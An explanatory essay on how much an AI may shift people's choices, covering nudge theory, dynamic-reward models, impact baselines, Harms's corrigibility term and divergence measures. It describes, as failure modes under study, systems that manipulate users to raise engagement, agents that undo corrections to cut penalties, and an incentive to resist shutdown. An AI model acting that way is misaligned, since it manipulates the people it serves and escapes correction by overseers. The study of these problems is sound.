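# How much may an AI shift human choices? Unavoidable influence and quantitative limits

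## Why an AI cannot leave human choices unchanged

An AI system that people consult, or that selects what they read and watch, affects what they choose. *Influence* here means any difference a system makes to what a person chooses or prefers, whether welcome or not. A chatbot's warning about a drug interaction counts, and so does a flattering sales pitch. Researchers worry about influence mainly because a capable system could use it to manipulate people. Banning all influence would prevent manipulation, but it would also prevent advice, teaching and warnings, which work by changing what people choose. Designers could instead measure influence and cap it. The case for a cap begins with the claim that no AI people deal with can have zero influence.

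Maya has a job offer in another city. Without AI, she would accept it with probability 50%. Before deciding, she describes the offer to an AI assistant and asks for its view.

The 50% summarises Maya's *choice distribution*, the probabilities with which she would pick each available option. If a conversation about rents changes her probability of accepting to 40%, the assistant has influenced her, even if she ends up accepting. The assistant's *policy* is the rule by which it picks its actions in each situation, including what it says about rents, what it leaves out, and when it asks a question back or declines to answer. Influence belongs to policies more than to single messages. For example, a policy of raising the subject of rents only with people who sound eager to move has an effect that can't be seen in any single message.

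An assistant can shift Maya's choice distribution by changing her options, her beliefs or her preferences. It changes her options if it drafts a letter that persuades the employer to allow two days a week of remote work. It changes her beliefs if it tells her that rents in the new city are a third higher than she assumed. It changes her preferences if several evenings of conversation with it lead her to care more about adventure and less about living near her parents. The probability that she accepts might move by ten points in each case, so one could not tell from the number alone which had changed. The categories can also overlap, since a vivid description of the city both informs Maya and makes the city more appealing to her.

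### The argument, premise by premise

The argument that influence is unavoidable runs as follows.

1. What a person chooses depends on what the person knows and on the circumstances of the choice.
2. Every output of an AI alters what the person knows or alters those circumstances.
3. Once the person expects an answer, silence alters them too.
4. So no conduct available to the AI has zero influence.

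There is good evidence that choices depend on information and circumstances. Thaler, Sunstein and Balz (2012) observe in *Choice Architecture* that people decide in environments full of features, noticed and unnoticed, that can sway them. In the best-known example, which Thaler and Sunstein (2003) cite in *Libertarian Paternalism*, initial enrollment in retirement plans at American companies was 49% when employees had to fill in a form to join and 86% when they were enrolled unless they opted out. They add that in a fully rational world the default would matter little, at least when the stakes are high. But even fully rational people's choices would depend on information. A perfectly rational Maya would ignore the order in which the assistant lists the pros and cons, but she would still respond to the news about rents.

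The legal scholar Gregory Mitchell objected in 2005 that people can overcome contextual influence, because asking them to give reasons for their choices weakens the effect of how the options are worded. Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, answer with the example of Jeff, a high-school senior who reads the cafeteria's posters about how food displays steer him and heeds them until he gets busy with exams. His capacity for reflection is limited, so he has to choose where to use it. For an assistant, a simpler reply is that prompting Maya for her reasons also changes the circumstances of her choice. Still, the evidence does not show that every choice is sensitive to every influence. For example, a person who would never leave her home town accepts with probability zero, whatever the assistant tells her about rents.

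The claim that every output has an effect is the weakest step in the argument. Strictly speaking, it is false, because some outputs leave the distribution of a person's choices unchanged. The assistant might repeat a salary figure that Maya already knows. Or it might give her one consideration for moving and one against that cancel exactly, so that she is still 50% likely to move even though her beliefs have changed. But nobody can rely on this happening by chance. To do it deliberately, the assistant would need a model of how Maya responds to each consideration and would have to choose its words to keep her at 50%, which looks a lot like steering. It is still true that no informative answer is guaranteed to leave the distribution exactly as it was. This weaker claim seems to be enough to show that an AI could not knowingly comply with a rule of zero influence while doing anything much.

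The effect of silence is harder to assess. If Maya asks about the offer and the assistant declines to discuss it, she may take the refusal as a sign that something is wrong with the job. She may let the deadline pass, or ask her brother, who wants her to stay. Thaler and Sunstein make a parallel point about pensions, where the employer chooses what happens to employees who do nothing and need not leave them without savings. They also argue that an employer can't avoid influencing employees by making everyone choose explicitly. Compulsory choice raised enrolment above the level under opt-in, though by less than automatic enrolment did.

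The premise that silence influences Maya depends on her expecting an answer. An assistant she has never heard of leaves her at 50%. The premise also depends on the *baseline*, the case against which one measures influence. If the baseline is the AI doing nothing, silence has zero influence by definition. Silence can count as influence only against a different baseline, such as a world in which Maya had no assistant to ask. People dispute which baseline is right, but a rule of zero influence works poorly under both. Even refusing to answer can break the rule if the baseline is a world without the assistant, while a baseline of inaction permits refusing but hardly anything else.

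Excluding tiny effects from the definition of influence cannot save a ban on influence, because the ban then becomes a cap. The exclusion does fit the ordinary use of the word. If the placement of a comma moves Maya from 50% to 50.001%, few people would say that the assistant influenced her. But anyone who reserves the word for effects above a certain size has to name that size, and the ban would then allow every effect below it.

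A variant of the objection sets aside accidental effects of any size. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), a post on a philosophy blog, recommends focusing on influence that is non-accidental, whether or not anyone intends it. A video recommender tuned for engagement has this kind of influence, because its function is to keep people watching. This restriction would set aside the effect of the comma but not that of the answer about rents, since the assistant's purpose is to inform Maya's decision. The same post borrows an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in which a passenger warns a driver about an obstacle and clearly influences the driver without doing anything wrong.

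### The parallel debate about nudges

Economists and philosophers have debated the same problem for more than twenty years, but about governments and employers rather than AIs. Their debate is about the *nudge*, a change in how someone presents options that predictably steers people without removing any option or changing their economic incentives. Thaler and Sunstein imagine a company cafeteria director who discovers that the order of the dishes affects what customers take. She could choose the order she thinks leaves customers best off, a random order, or the order that makes them as obese as possible, but she has to put the dishes in some order. Thaler and Sunstein conclude that, since some order will shape what people eat, it is better to discuss which order to use than whether to have one.

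In *Nudging and Choice Architecture*, Sunstein (2015) later generalised the claim, counting nature, the weather and custom among the things that nudge. He called it pointless to object to nudging as such, though reasonable to object to particular nudges. Some critics saw nudging as a threat to human agency. Sunstein (2015) replied in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction* that people always exercise agency within some choice architecture, his term for the setting in which options appear.

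The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Bryan Welch had already given the main reply in a 2010 essay. *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (Collins, 2018) quotes its central passages. Hausman and Welch grant that unavoidable shaping must be permissible, but deny that this settles what one person may deliberately do to another. Even if an undesigned environment would have distorted a choice just as strongly, they write, "calculated shaping of choices still imposes the will of one agent on another". They accept that rational persuasion may always shape people too, through a soft smile or an air of authority. But they see a large difference in aim between offering people facts and valid arguments and exploiting their inattention to get them to choose something they do not judge to be best.

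Ivanković and Moles think that both camps treat several distinct claims as one. It is inevitable, and "trivially so", that environments influence choices, and nobody in the debate denies it. But the cafeteria manager can avoid paternalism by aiming at profit. She can also avoid nudging by putting the desserts somewhere so inconvenient that the push is no longer easy to resist. These points favour Hausman and Welch, but Ivanković and Moles then defend a narrower claim of inevitability, which depends on what the manager knows.

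Ivanković and Moles describe a manager, Carolyn, who has a fairly good idea of how her customers will behave under every possible arrangement, including the one that would result if she did nothing. If a customer complains that she is manipulating him, she can answer that she would know the effect of any arrangement she picked. Her colleague, Naïve Bill, understands the effect of only one arrangement and is keen to try it. The complaint does apply to him, because he could have refrained. Later, staff who don't understand the effects of layouts happen to reproduce Carolyn's. An expert named James takes over, sees what the layout will do, and leaves it in place. Ivanković and Moles hold that this is morally no different from Carolyn choosing the layout. Doing nothing is not neutral for someone who can predict the effects of both acting and not acting, but that person can still be criticized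 for the direction in which the arrangement pushes people.

This applies fairly directly to AI assistants. A developer who has tested many phrasings, including refusals, on a large number of users is in Carolyn's position. Ivanković and Moles require only predictions about groups, not about Maya in particular, and they allow occasional mistakes. A developer who has tested only one persuasive phrasing is closer to Bill's position.

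Randomising would not always let the developer avoid steering people's choices. Ivanković and Moles concede that it is conceivable in some settings. In others it makes little sense, since a doctor, for example, cannot easily randomise how she words a diagnosis. A fully random cafeteria layout might also give prominence to iron-supplemented food, which is dangerous for people with hemochromatosis, a condition in which the body accumulates iron. A manager who rules out the harmful layouts is again designing the cafeteria. Likewise, if an assistant drew its answers to Maya at random, someone would first have to remove the false ones.

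Hausman and Welch's point still holds to some degree. Because the assistant cannot avoid influencing Maya, having some effect on her is not in itself grounds for complaint. But this does not excuse a developer whom the employer pays to get her to accept.

### A formal definition of influence

A *Markov decision process* is the standard mathematical model of an agent acting over time. It specifies the states the world can be in, the actions the agent can take, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward, a number that scores each step. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. The scoring rule never changes, which works for chess but fits Maya poorly because her view of a good outcome may shift while she talks to the assistant.

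Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the scoring rule move. Their *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* adds a second variable, θ, for the person's evaluative state. Each step then goes like this:

1. The world is in some state *s*, and the person is in some evaluative state θ. For Maya, *s* could hold the terms of the offer and θ the weight she gives to the new city against home.
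2. The AI takes an action, which may be to do nothing.
3. Each possible θ comes with its own reward function, so the same step can score well under one θ and badly under another.
4. Both *s* and θ move to new values, with probabilities that depend on the old values and on the action.

Carroll and colleagues let θ include anything that affects how a person evaluates things, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. They doubt that a change in belief alone should count as a change in someone's reward function, but they expect the two kinds of change to be very hard to separate in practice.

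To define influence they ask what would have happened without the AI's intervention. Let the AI follow the inaction policy, which does nothing at every step. The person's evaluative state still changes, as people's views do, and traces a path θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on. Since chance plays a part, there is a probability distribution over such paths, which Carroll and colleagues call the natural reward evolution. A policy π influences the person if it produces a different distribution:

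P(path of θ | π) ≠ P(path of θ | inaction)

The definition sets no minimum size for influence. If Maya's attachment to home would fade within a month with probability 0.30 under inaction and 0.31 with the assistant's help, the assistant influences her. The direction and permanence of the change do not matter, because the comparison covers the whole path, not only its end. The definition does not require intention either. Carroll and colleagues mention that even a policy that acts purely at random influences a person if its actions happen to disturb their evaluations. However, the definition is narrower than influence on choice distributions in one respect. If an assistant wins Maya a better contract without changing θ, it makes her more likely to accept but does not influence her in this sense.

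The paper's main example concerns Bob, whom an AI can either leave alone or expose to conspiracy content. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, but he returns to his natural state if the AI then does nothing. Bob scores exposure at -100 in his natural state and at 100 once influenced. We can take the value of being left alone from a second example, which Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical. In it, an AI trainer can nudge a tired woman named Diana off the couch, and Diana in her original state scores the AI doing nothing at 10.

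Now suppose that a designer scores every step by whatever Bob thinks at the time. Recommender systems that maximise total engagement do something close to this, since each click reflects the user's current state. The running totals are:

| Steps | Always expose, scored by Bob as he is at each step | Always do nothing | Always expose, scored throughout by natural Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -100 | 10 | -100 |
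| 2 | 0 | 20 | -200 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 | -300 |
| 4 | 200 | 40 | -400 |

From the third step onwards, exposure scores higher. The highest-scoring policy is to convert Bob at once and keep him converted. This loses 100 at first, but his later approval quickly makes up for it. Natural Bob would regard the same three steps as a loss of 300.

Shortening the AI's planning horizon to two steps would remove the incentive in this example, but not in general. In another of the paper's examples, clickbait earns clicks at once but loses the user's trust later, so only a short-sighted system serves it. Scoring everything by the person's original preferences does not solve the problem either. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the best policy by that measure is to keep him one. Carroll and colleagues also use the philosopher Derek Parfit's case of a man whose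 great ambition is to be a poet but who would be miserable as one. An AI that optimizes for his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although he comes to hate it.

### What a ban on all influence leaves

A natural response to these failures is to forbid influence outright. Carroll and colleagues express this ban as a constraint on the AI's policy. The AI maximises the person's reward, as the person sees it at each step, but may use only policies that give the path of θ exactly the same distribution as if the AI did nothing. They then work out the best such policy in five small examples.

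The constraint gives a good result for Bob. Exposure changes the path of θ, so the AI leaves him alone. The would-be poet also keeps his old life. But the trainer leaves Diana on the couch, scrolling through her phone, although an energised Diana would be glad of the nudge. In a fourth example, a man drinks less water than he wants to. The AI could get him to drink more by making him anxious about dehydration, but it does nothing. The constrained system acts only in the clickbait example, where it serves ordinary news. But that example has no do-nothing action, and news appears to stand in for it, as the content a recommender would serve by default.

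So inaction is the only optimal policy in four of the five cases, and in the fifth the system sticks to its default. This doesn't prove the same for all AI systems, because the examples are tiny, with two or three actions each, and Carroll and colleagues built them to show how objectives can fail. A richer model would include some actions that help a person without affecting θ, such as booking Maya's train to the interview. But it is doubtful that adding such actions would make much difference, because the constraint requires two probability distributions to be exactly equal, and almost any conversation will make them differ. Carroll and colleagues expect most real systems that deal with people to affect their preferences, whatever the designers intend. They also note that influence may be the main reason to have tutoring software or therapy chatbots.

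The ban also has a perverse effect. Suppose a recruiter has sent Maya a misleading account of the job, and she would come to believe it and strongly want the move if the assistant did nothing. A warning from the assistant would change what she believes and wants, so the constraint forbids it. The constraint leaves the recruiter's influence untouched because it measures change against what would happen if the assistant did nothing, which includes the effect of the recruiter's letter.

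Carroll and colleagues consider a less strict rule, which permits only influence that every version of the person would endorse, but in many settings it too may leave inaction as the only option. A designer can also loosen the ban by requiring that the distance between the two distributions be no more than some *tolerance*, ε, instead of requiring that they be equal. Setting ε to zero gives the old prohibition. If ε is slightly above zero, the assistant may tell Maya about the rents, or about the recruiter, provided that the expected shift stays within the tolerance. The designer then has to specify how to measure distance, in which units, and from which starting point.

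## Measuring a shift in choices, and against what

A month ago there was a 50% chance that Maya would accept the job, and today there is a 40% chance. This ten-point drop measures the assistant's influence only if she would have stayed at 50% without the assistant, and "without the assistant" can mean several things. A cap on influence therefore needs a baseline as well as a unit.

The easiest comparison is with Maya's own past. A *fixed baseline* is Maya as she was at the start, and a *rolling baseline* is Maya as she was just before the latest interaction. A designer can establish both by asking her at the time, but both attribute to the assistant changes it did not cause. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), a study of software agents that do needless damage while carrying out a task, includes a test that shows a possible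 result. A dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer, and the agent loses points for irreversible departures from the starting state. Eating is irreversible, so the agent takes the sushi off the belt. An assistant with a fixed baseline would have a similar reason to keep Maya's friends and her own experience from changing her opinions.

The other candidates compare Maya with how she would be now if the assistant had acted differently. Three cases with invented numbers help distinguish these candidates.

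- **Teaching.** Maya asks the assistant for four weekly lessons in moral philosophy. She comes to think that she owes her parents more than she had assumed, and her probability of accepting falls from 50% to 40% in equal steps.
- **Shielding.** A recruiter sends Maya a misleading letter every week for four weeks. The letters would raise her probability from 50% to 80% in equal steps, but the assistant corrects each one and she stays at 50%.
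- **Reliance.** Maya has consulted the assistant about every large decision for two years. With its help she is at 50%. If it fell silent this week, she would probably miss the deadline, and her probability would drop to 20%. If she had never had it, she would be at 60%.

The table shows the assistant's influence in percentage points. In the human adviser row, we assume that a competent person in the assistant's place would have left Maya at 42%, 55% and 55%.

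| What the assistant does in the baseline | Teaching | Shielding | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the start | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Nothing for the latest week only | 2.5 | 7.5 | 30 |
| Freezes for one minute | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Gives way to a human adviser | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Gives way to Maya's own ideal reflection | unknown | unknown | unknown |

### Doing nothing, from the start or for one step

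Carroll and colleagues define influence relative to inaction from the start. This baseline gives a sensible size for the effect of the philosophy lessons, ten points, but doesn't reflect the fact that Maya asked for them. In the shielding case, it attributes 30 points of influence to the assistant for keeping her choices unchanged, and the assistant could reduce that to zero only by letting the letters change them.

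This baseline can also reward an agent for undoing its own good work. Krakovna and colleagues put a vase on the conveyor belt, where it will break when it reaches the end, and reward the agent for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the agent keeps losing points while the vase is intact. The agent takes the vase off, collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt. Researchers call this *offsetting*. An assistant that had earned its reward for an accurate warning could likewise reduce its penalty by persuading Maya to believe the recruiter's story again.

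In the reliance case, even the baseline is hard to define. A Maya who had lived for two years without the assistant might have different friends, a different job, or another company's assistant. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) mentions a further ambiguity in a note. Never deploying an agent is slightly different from deploying one that does nothing, because an agent's mere presence can have effects.

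The *stepwise inaction* baseline is what would have happened if the agent had acted as it did until the latest step, then done nothing at that step. Each effect counts once, when it happens, so the agent gains nothing by reversing it later. Krakovna and colleagues found that this baseline, combined with a suitable measure of deviation, avoided both the sushi problem and the vase problem. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses it because inaction then carries no penalty and no action is penalized more than once.

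For a person who relies on the AI, however, one step of silence can be drastic. The stepwise baseline gives 30 points in Maya's case, mostly because a sudden silence would hurt her badly. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a highway, where doing nothing would probably cause a crash. By this measure, an assistant that people can't do without counts as very influential whenever it answers as usual.

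The same baseline can also give too low a figure if the influence has already taken hold. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues report a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Moving from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one shifted users' opinions in a conservative direction. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to think the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. But moving people the other way had no comparable effect, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). This seems to be partly because the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists,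 whom they kept following after it was turned off. The algorithm's influence therefore looks close to zero when measured by turning it off for existing users, but is about five points when measured by turning it on for people who are new to it.

Delayed effects are also hard to measure. Suppose the assistant recommends a podcast that will turn Maya against city life over two months. On the day of the recommendation, her views are the same with or without it, and by the time they have changed, the change is part of the baseline. The usual remedy is an *inaction rollout*. The designer simulates one future in which the assistant recommends the podcast and then makes no further recommendations, and another in which it makes none from today, and compares the two. The designer must still decide how far ahead to simulate. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of this literature, points out that the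 window must be long enough for the delayed effects to show.

Rollouts handle corrections poorly. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) describes an agent that has to open a door to do its task, after which the wind will break a vase unless the agent closes the door. The measure penalizes the agent for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, and closing the door afterward doesn't remove the penalty. An assistant fares worse if the measure counts shifts in both directions, because it is penalized for giving Maya a false impression and again for correcting it.

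If the comparison ran from the start, the correction would cancel the first penalty, which is why the 2020 paper recommends it. But the agent would then again have an incentive to put the rescued vase back on the belt. The paper proposes to keep rewarding the agent for the finished task, so that it would lose too much reward by undoing it. Lindner and colleagues object that this gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown, since shutdown would end those rewards. They conclude that offsetting is still unsolved and that the field needs a new baseline.

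### Harms's similarity term and the frozen minute

In 2024 Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a formula for *corrigibility*, roughly an AI's willingness to let the people in charge correct it. He multiplied a measure of those people's power by a second factor, meant to guard against manipulation:

sim( P(V | π), P(V | π₀) )

V stands for the person's values, π for the AI's policy and π₀ for the policy of doing nothing. P(V | π) gives the probability of each set of values the person might end up with if the AI follows π. The function sim equals 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they do not overlap. Because Harms multiplies the factors, an AI that greatly changes someone's values gets a low score even if it also gives them a lot of power.

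Harms acknowledged several faults in this term. It discourages the AI from helping people change in ways they would endorse on reflection, even by discussing the history of philosophy. It might also lead the AI to brainwash people into unlearning whatever it had taught them, which is another case of offsetting. Finally, if the AI did nothing, its owners would presumably replace it with another AI. If that replacement would have changed their values, the term gives the first AI a reason to produce the same change itself.

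Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argued in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that Harms had understated the problem, since even plain facts can change what a person wants. Harms replied in the comments that the term protects a person's values but not their plans. The AI may tell someone that the store is closed, which changes their plan to go there, but it should not change how much they care about pigs by telling them intense stories about pigs' suffering. Byrnes then added a note that his objection might be overstated.

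If Harms is right, news about rents doesn't count against the assistant, even if it moves Maya by ten points, but the philosophy lessons do. This distinction seems reasonable, but it requires the AI to tell a change in Maya's values from a change in her beliefs, and it can't do that from her choices alone.

The most damaging exchange about the proposal was over the shielding case. A reader objected that the AI could not defend people against manipulation by others, apparently even at their request. The term shares this flaw with the ban on all influence, because the manipulator succeeds in the world where the AI does nothing. Harms agreed and added that the AI could not even let people use a general-purpose tool, such as a fortress, to keep manipulators out. In the extreme case, the AI might manipulate people on behalf of outsiders who would otherwise have done so themselves.

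Harms suggests fixing this by making the inaction very short. Each minute, a hypothetical quantum coin has a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of freezing the AI, which otherwise acts normally. The baseline is what the person's values would be if the coin had just frozen the AI. Harms expects this to roughly match what the person values now, when the AI is not acting on them at that moment. This baseline lets the AI build the fortress on request, because a minute's pause would not let the manipulator in. The freeze also leaves Maya's history unchanged and gives nobody time to install a replacement.

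However, a frozen minute makes almost no difference in any of Maya's three cases, unless it is the last minute before her deadline. The device permits the lessons and the warnings, but it would also permit a gradual campaign to change her mind, since no single minute of the campaign matters much. Every rolling baseline has this weakness, because small shifts can add up without ever counting as large. Harms later withdrew the whole formula, but for a different reason, an error in the power factor.

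### A human adviser, or Maya after ideal reflection

Alternatively, the designer can compare the assistant's effect on Maya's choices with that of an ordinary human adviser. If a human philosophy teacher would have taken her to 42%, the assistant is responsible for only two extra points. A friend might have warned her about three of the recruiter's letters and missed the fourth. This comparison fits the common view that an AI may have as much influence as a good teacher. In the discussion of Harms's proposal, one commenter suggested a related standard, in which the AI has the amount of influence typical of the ways it could carry out an instruction. If Maya asks to learn philosophy, she should expect to change her mind somewhat, but no more than people usually do after such lessons.

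But the designer has to decide which human adviser to imagine. An ordinary adviser could be a salesman, and an assistant that only matched a salesman could still manipulate Maya quite effectively. Good teachers also differ, so one might leave her at 42% and another at 60%. If the measure counts every departure from the adviser, it also penalizes an assistant that influences Maya less than the adviser would. The designer can avoid this by penalizing only the excess, but then has to define excess for cases where the assistant and the adviser push in opposite directions.

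The last candidate is what Maya would conclude if she could reflect for as long as she liked in good conditions. As Byrnes describes it, an AI manipulates a person if it pushes them away from that conclusion and gives counsel if it pushes them towards it. In principle, this handles the first two cases. The lessons are fine if they bring Maya closer to her considered view, and so are the warnings if she would eventually have seen through the recruiter. But Byrnes asks whether the result of such reflection is well defined, whether a person with infinite time would go mad, and whether anyone would be happy with the outcome.

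This baseline is also difficult to use for a cap. An assistant can always score zero under the inaction baselines by doing nothing, but under this one it would score zero by moving Maya all the way to her ideal conclusion, however large the move. A system confident about where her reflection would end could move her there in an afternoon and report no deviation.

A comment on Byrnes's post describes, with low confidence, a related idea from the Alignment Research Center. The AI considers the future selves a person would have after each action it could take, and takes an action only if those selves on the whole approve. Suppose the AI could show someone experiences that favour cats and equally strong ones that favour dogs. The future selves would then spread evenly around the person's present view, so under most ways of combining them the person's view would stay the same. If there is one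 powerful experience in favour of cats and none in favour of dogs, the result depends on how much weight the designer gives to the futures without that experience. The proposal therefore requires a weighting of the AI's possible actions, though it doesn't require treating "doing nothing" as a special case.

### Three ways to measure the distance

A baseline supplies a second probability distribution. Call Maya's choices with the assistant P and her choices under the baseline Q. *Total variation* adds up the differences in probability over all the options and halves the sum:

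TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

With two options, total variation is the size of the change in either option's probability. If Maya's chance of accepting rises from 50% to 60%, her chance of declining falls by the same amount, so the total variation is 0.1. If it rises from 50% to 90%, the total variation is 0.4. If we pair cases across the two worlds so that Maya's choices agree as often as the probabilities allow, total variation is the share of pairs in which she chooses differently.

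The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. The shift in *log-odds* is

log₂ [ P/(1 − P) ] − log₂ [ Q/(1 − Q) ]

where P and Q are now just the probabilities of accepting. A shift of one bit doubles the odds. From 50% to 60% the odds go from 1 to 1.5, which is 0.58 bits, and from 50% to 90% they go from 1 to 9, which is 3.17 bits. This is the natural scale for evidence. By Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence of a given strength adds the same amount to a person's log-odds for a claim whether they began as a sceptic or a believer. In percentage points, the same evidence would seem weak for someone who was nearly certain already.

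*KL divergence*, named after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of each option and averages it over what Maya does with the assistant's help:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [ P(x)/Q(x) ]

For the move from 50% to 60%, this gives 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.5) = 0.158 − 0.129 = 0.029 bits. For the move from 50% to 90%, it gives 0.763 − 0.232 = 0.53 bits. One can read the result as the average amount of evidence a single choice gives an observer that the assistant influenced it. To gather one bit of evidence, the observer would need about 34 choices at 0.029 bits each, or about two at 0.53 bits each.

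| Probability of accepting, baseline → with assistant | Total variation | Log-odds shift (bits) | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% → 60% | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.029 |
| 50% → 90% | 0.40 | 3.17 | 0.53 |
| 90% → 50% | 0.40 | −3.17 | 0.74 |
| 1% → 11% | 0.10 | 3.61 | 0.24 |
| 0.0001% → 0.1% | 0.001 | 9.97 | 0.009 |

Total variation treats a shift from 50% to 60% the same as one from 1% to 11%, although the second turns something Maya would almost never have done into a real possibility. That is a serious fault if the choice is whether to hand her savings to a stranger. Log-odds can overstate shifts between very small probabilities. By that measure, going from one in a million to one in a thousand is the largest shift in the table, though it would change what she does in about one in a thousand cases. The log-odds shift also applies only to two options at a time.

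KL divergence gives little weight to small shifts. Near 50% it grows roughly with the square of the change, so the move to 90% is four times the move to 60% in total variation but eighteen times as large in bits. It also depends on direction, as the second and third rows show. If the assistant mentions a third possibility, a year abroad, that Maya would never have thought of, and she chooses it with probability 0.1%, the divergence is infinite because the baseline probability is zero. But if the assistant conceals an option that she would have taken with probability 1%, and her other probabilities rise in proportion, the divergence is only 0.014 bits. A cap on KL divergence would therefore prohibit the assistant from mentioning the year abroad but barely restrict the concealment.

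Harms suggests KL divergence as one way to define his similarity term, setting sim to e^−D, where D is the divergence in natural units. We can apply this to the shielding case by treating wanting the move as the value at stake. Maya has a 50% chance of wanting the move if the assistant shields her and an 80% chance if it doesn't. The divergence is 0.32 bits, or 0.22 in natural units, so the similarity is 0.8 and the assistant loses a fifth of its score for protecting her.

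### What averages hide

A company can rarely observe Maya's choice distribution because she faces this offer only once. Instead, it compares groups, as the experiment on X did, but the same group average can result from very different effects on individuals.

Suppose 1,000 people would each accept an offer with probability 50%. An assistant could move all of them to 55%, or it could leave 900 of them alone and make the other 100 certain to accept. In both scenarios the group's expected acceptance rate is 55%, so comparing the group's rates with and without the assistant gives a total variation of 0.05 and a KL divergence of 0.007 bits. If we could measure each person separately and then average, total variation would still be 0.05 in both scenarios. The average KL divergence would be 0.007 bits in the first and 0.1 bits in the second, because each of the 100 people contributes a full bit.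 KL divergence therefore reveals concentrated influence only if the designer computes it for each person.

Opposite effects can cancel out. If an assistant moves half of a group to a 90% chance of accepting and the other half to 10%, the group's acceptance rate is still 50%, and every group-level measure of the shift is zero. Recording the largest individual shift as well as the average would reveal this. But that requires a model of how each person would have chosen under the baseline, and errors in the model will be mistaken for influence.

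### Preference shifts in recommender systems

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to build such a model. A recommender optimized for long-term engagement can increase it by making its users' tastes easier to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues propose to predict such shifts before deployment. They train a neural network on records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what people picked, then use it to estimate how users' preferences would develop under a new recommender.

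They use two baselines. One is the user's initial preferences, a fixed baseline that they call very crude. The other is how the user's preferences would have moved with a recommender that picks items at random, which approximates having no recommender. For the items the user chose, they define the shift as the gap between how much the user values them now and how much the same user would have valued them with the baseline preferences. This distance differs from the three above.

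The study tested the method on simulated users because nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly. It made users with certain tastes more predictable, and therefore easier to engage, so that the recommender could gain by shifting users toward those tastes. The penalised systems got equal credit for engagement and for the two baseline ratings. The scores are averages over 1,000 simulated users' histories.

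| Recommender | Engagement | Same items, rated by initial preferences | Same items, rated by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty got the most engagement, but its users would have found the items worthless by their initial preferences. The penalty reversed this and reduced engagement by about 30%. Training on the learned model of users, instead of on the simulated users themselves, gave similar results, with a rating of 5.61 by initial preferences.

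These numbers show that the penalty works as designed when users behave as the simulation assumes. They are weaker evidence that it captures harmful influence, because Carroll and colleagues judged the systems by the same ratings they used to train them. In the last row, the users' initial selves like the items more than their current selves do, so the "distance" from the initial preferences is 5.28 − 6.21 = −0.93, whereas an ordinary distance cannot be negative. The measure records whether the baseline person would have been satisfied, so it would not detect a change of preferences that left their satisfaction intact.

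Two years later, Carroll and colleagues were more sceptical of using a person's initial preferences as the baseline, because a system that holds to them can lock them in, as it would with Bob if it first encountered him when he was a conspiracy theorist. The 2022 paper had already warned against a system that tries to keep preferences static, and had combined several standards partly to hedge against this. The later paper compares eight standards for serving a person whose preferences change, including initial preferences, and finds that each either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

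### Influence between artificial agents

The best-known use of KL divergence to score influence comes from work meant to increase influence. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues trained groups of software agents on two games in which each agent gains by being selfish but all do better if they cooperate. They gave some agents an extra reward for influencing others. They computed this reward for agents *k* and *j* as follows.

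1. Take the probabilities of *j*'s next action, given what *k* has just done.
2. Replace *k*'s action with others that it might have taken, and work out *j*'s probabilities in each case.
3. Average these, weighting each by how likely *k* was to take that action. The result is how *j* would act without knowing what *k* did.
4. The influence is the KL divergence of the first distribution from the average.

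Suppose the assistant talks to Maya about rents half the time, which brings her probability to 40%, and about career prospects the other half, which brings it to 60%. The average is 50%, so each conversation has an influence of 0.029 bits measured against that average.

In the experiments, groups with the influence reward eventually earned significantly more in both games than groups without it. In one game, an agent learned to move only when going after an apple. Its neighbour, which could not see as far, could then infer from the movement that an apple was nearby. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might also influence another in an uncooperative way. They argue that this is not a danger when the agents influence each other only through messages, because the listener learns from its own rewards and will ignore messages that do not help it. This is much less reassuring when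 the listener is a person, who can go on trusting a misleading adviser for years and whose idea of a reward may change.

Later work has changed both the measure and its purpose. *Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents* (2021) replaces KL divergence with a measure of how an agent's action changes the future rewards that other agents can expect. This is closer to measuring whether the influence matters to those it affects. Harms's term uses KL divergence again, but a larger shift lowers the AI's score.

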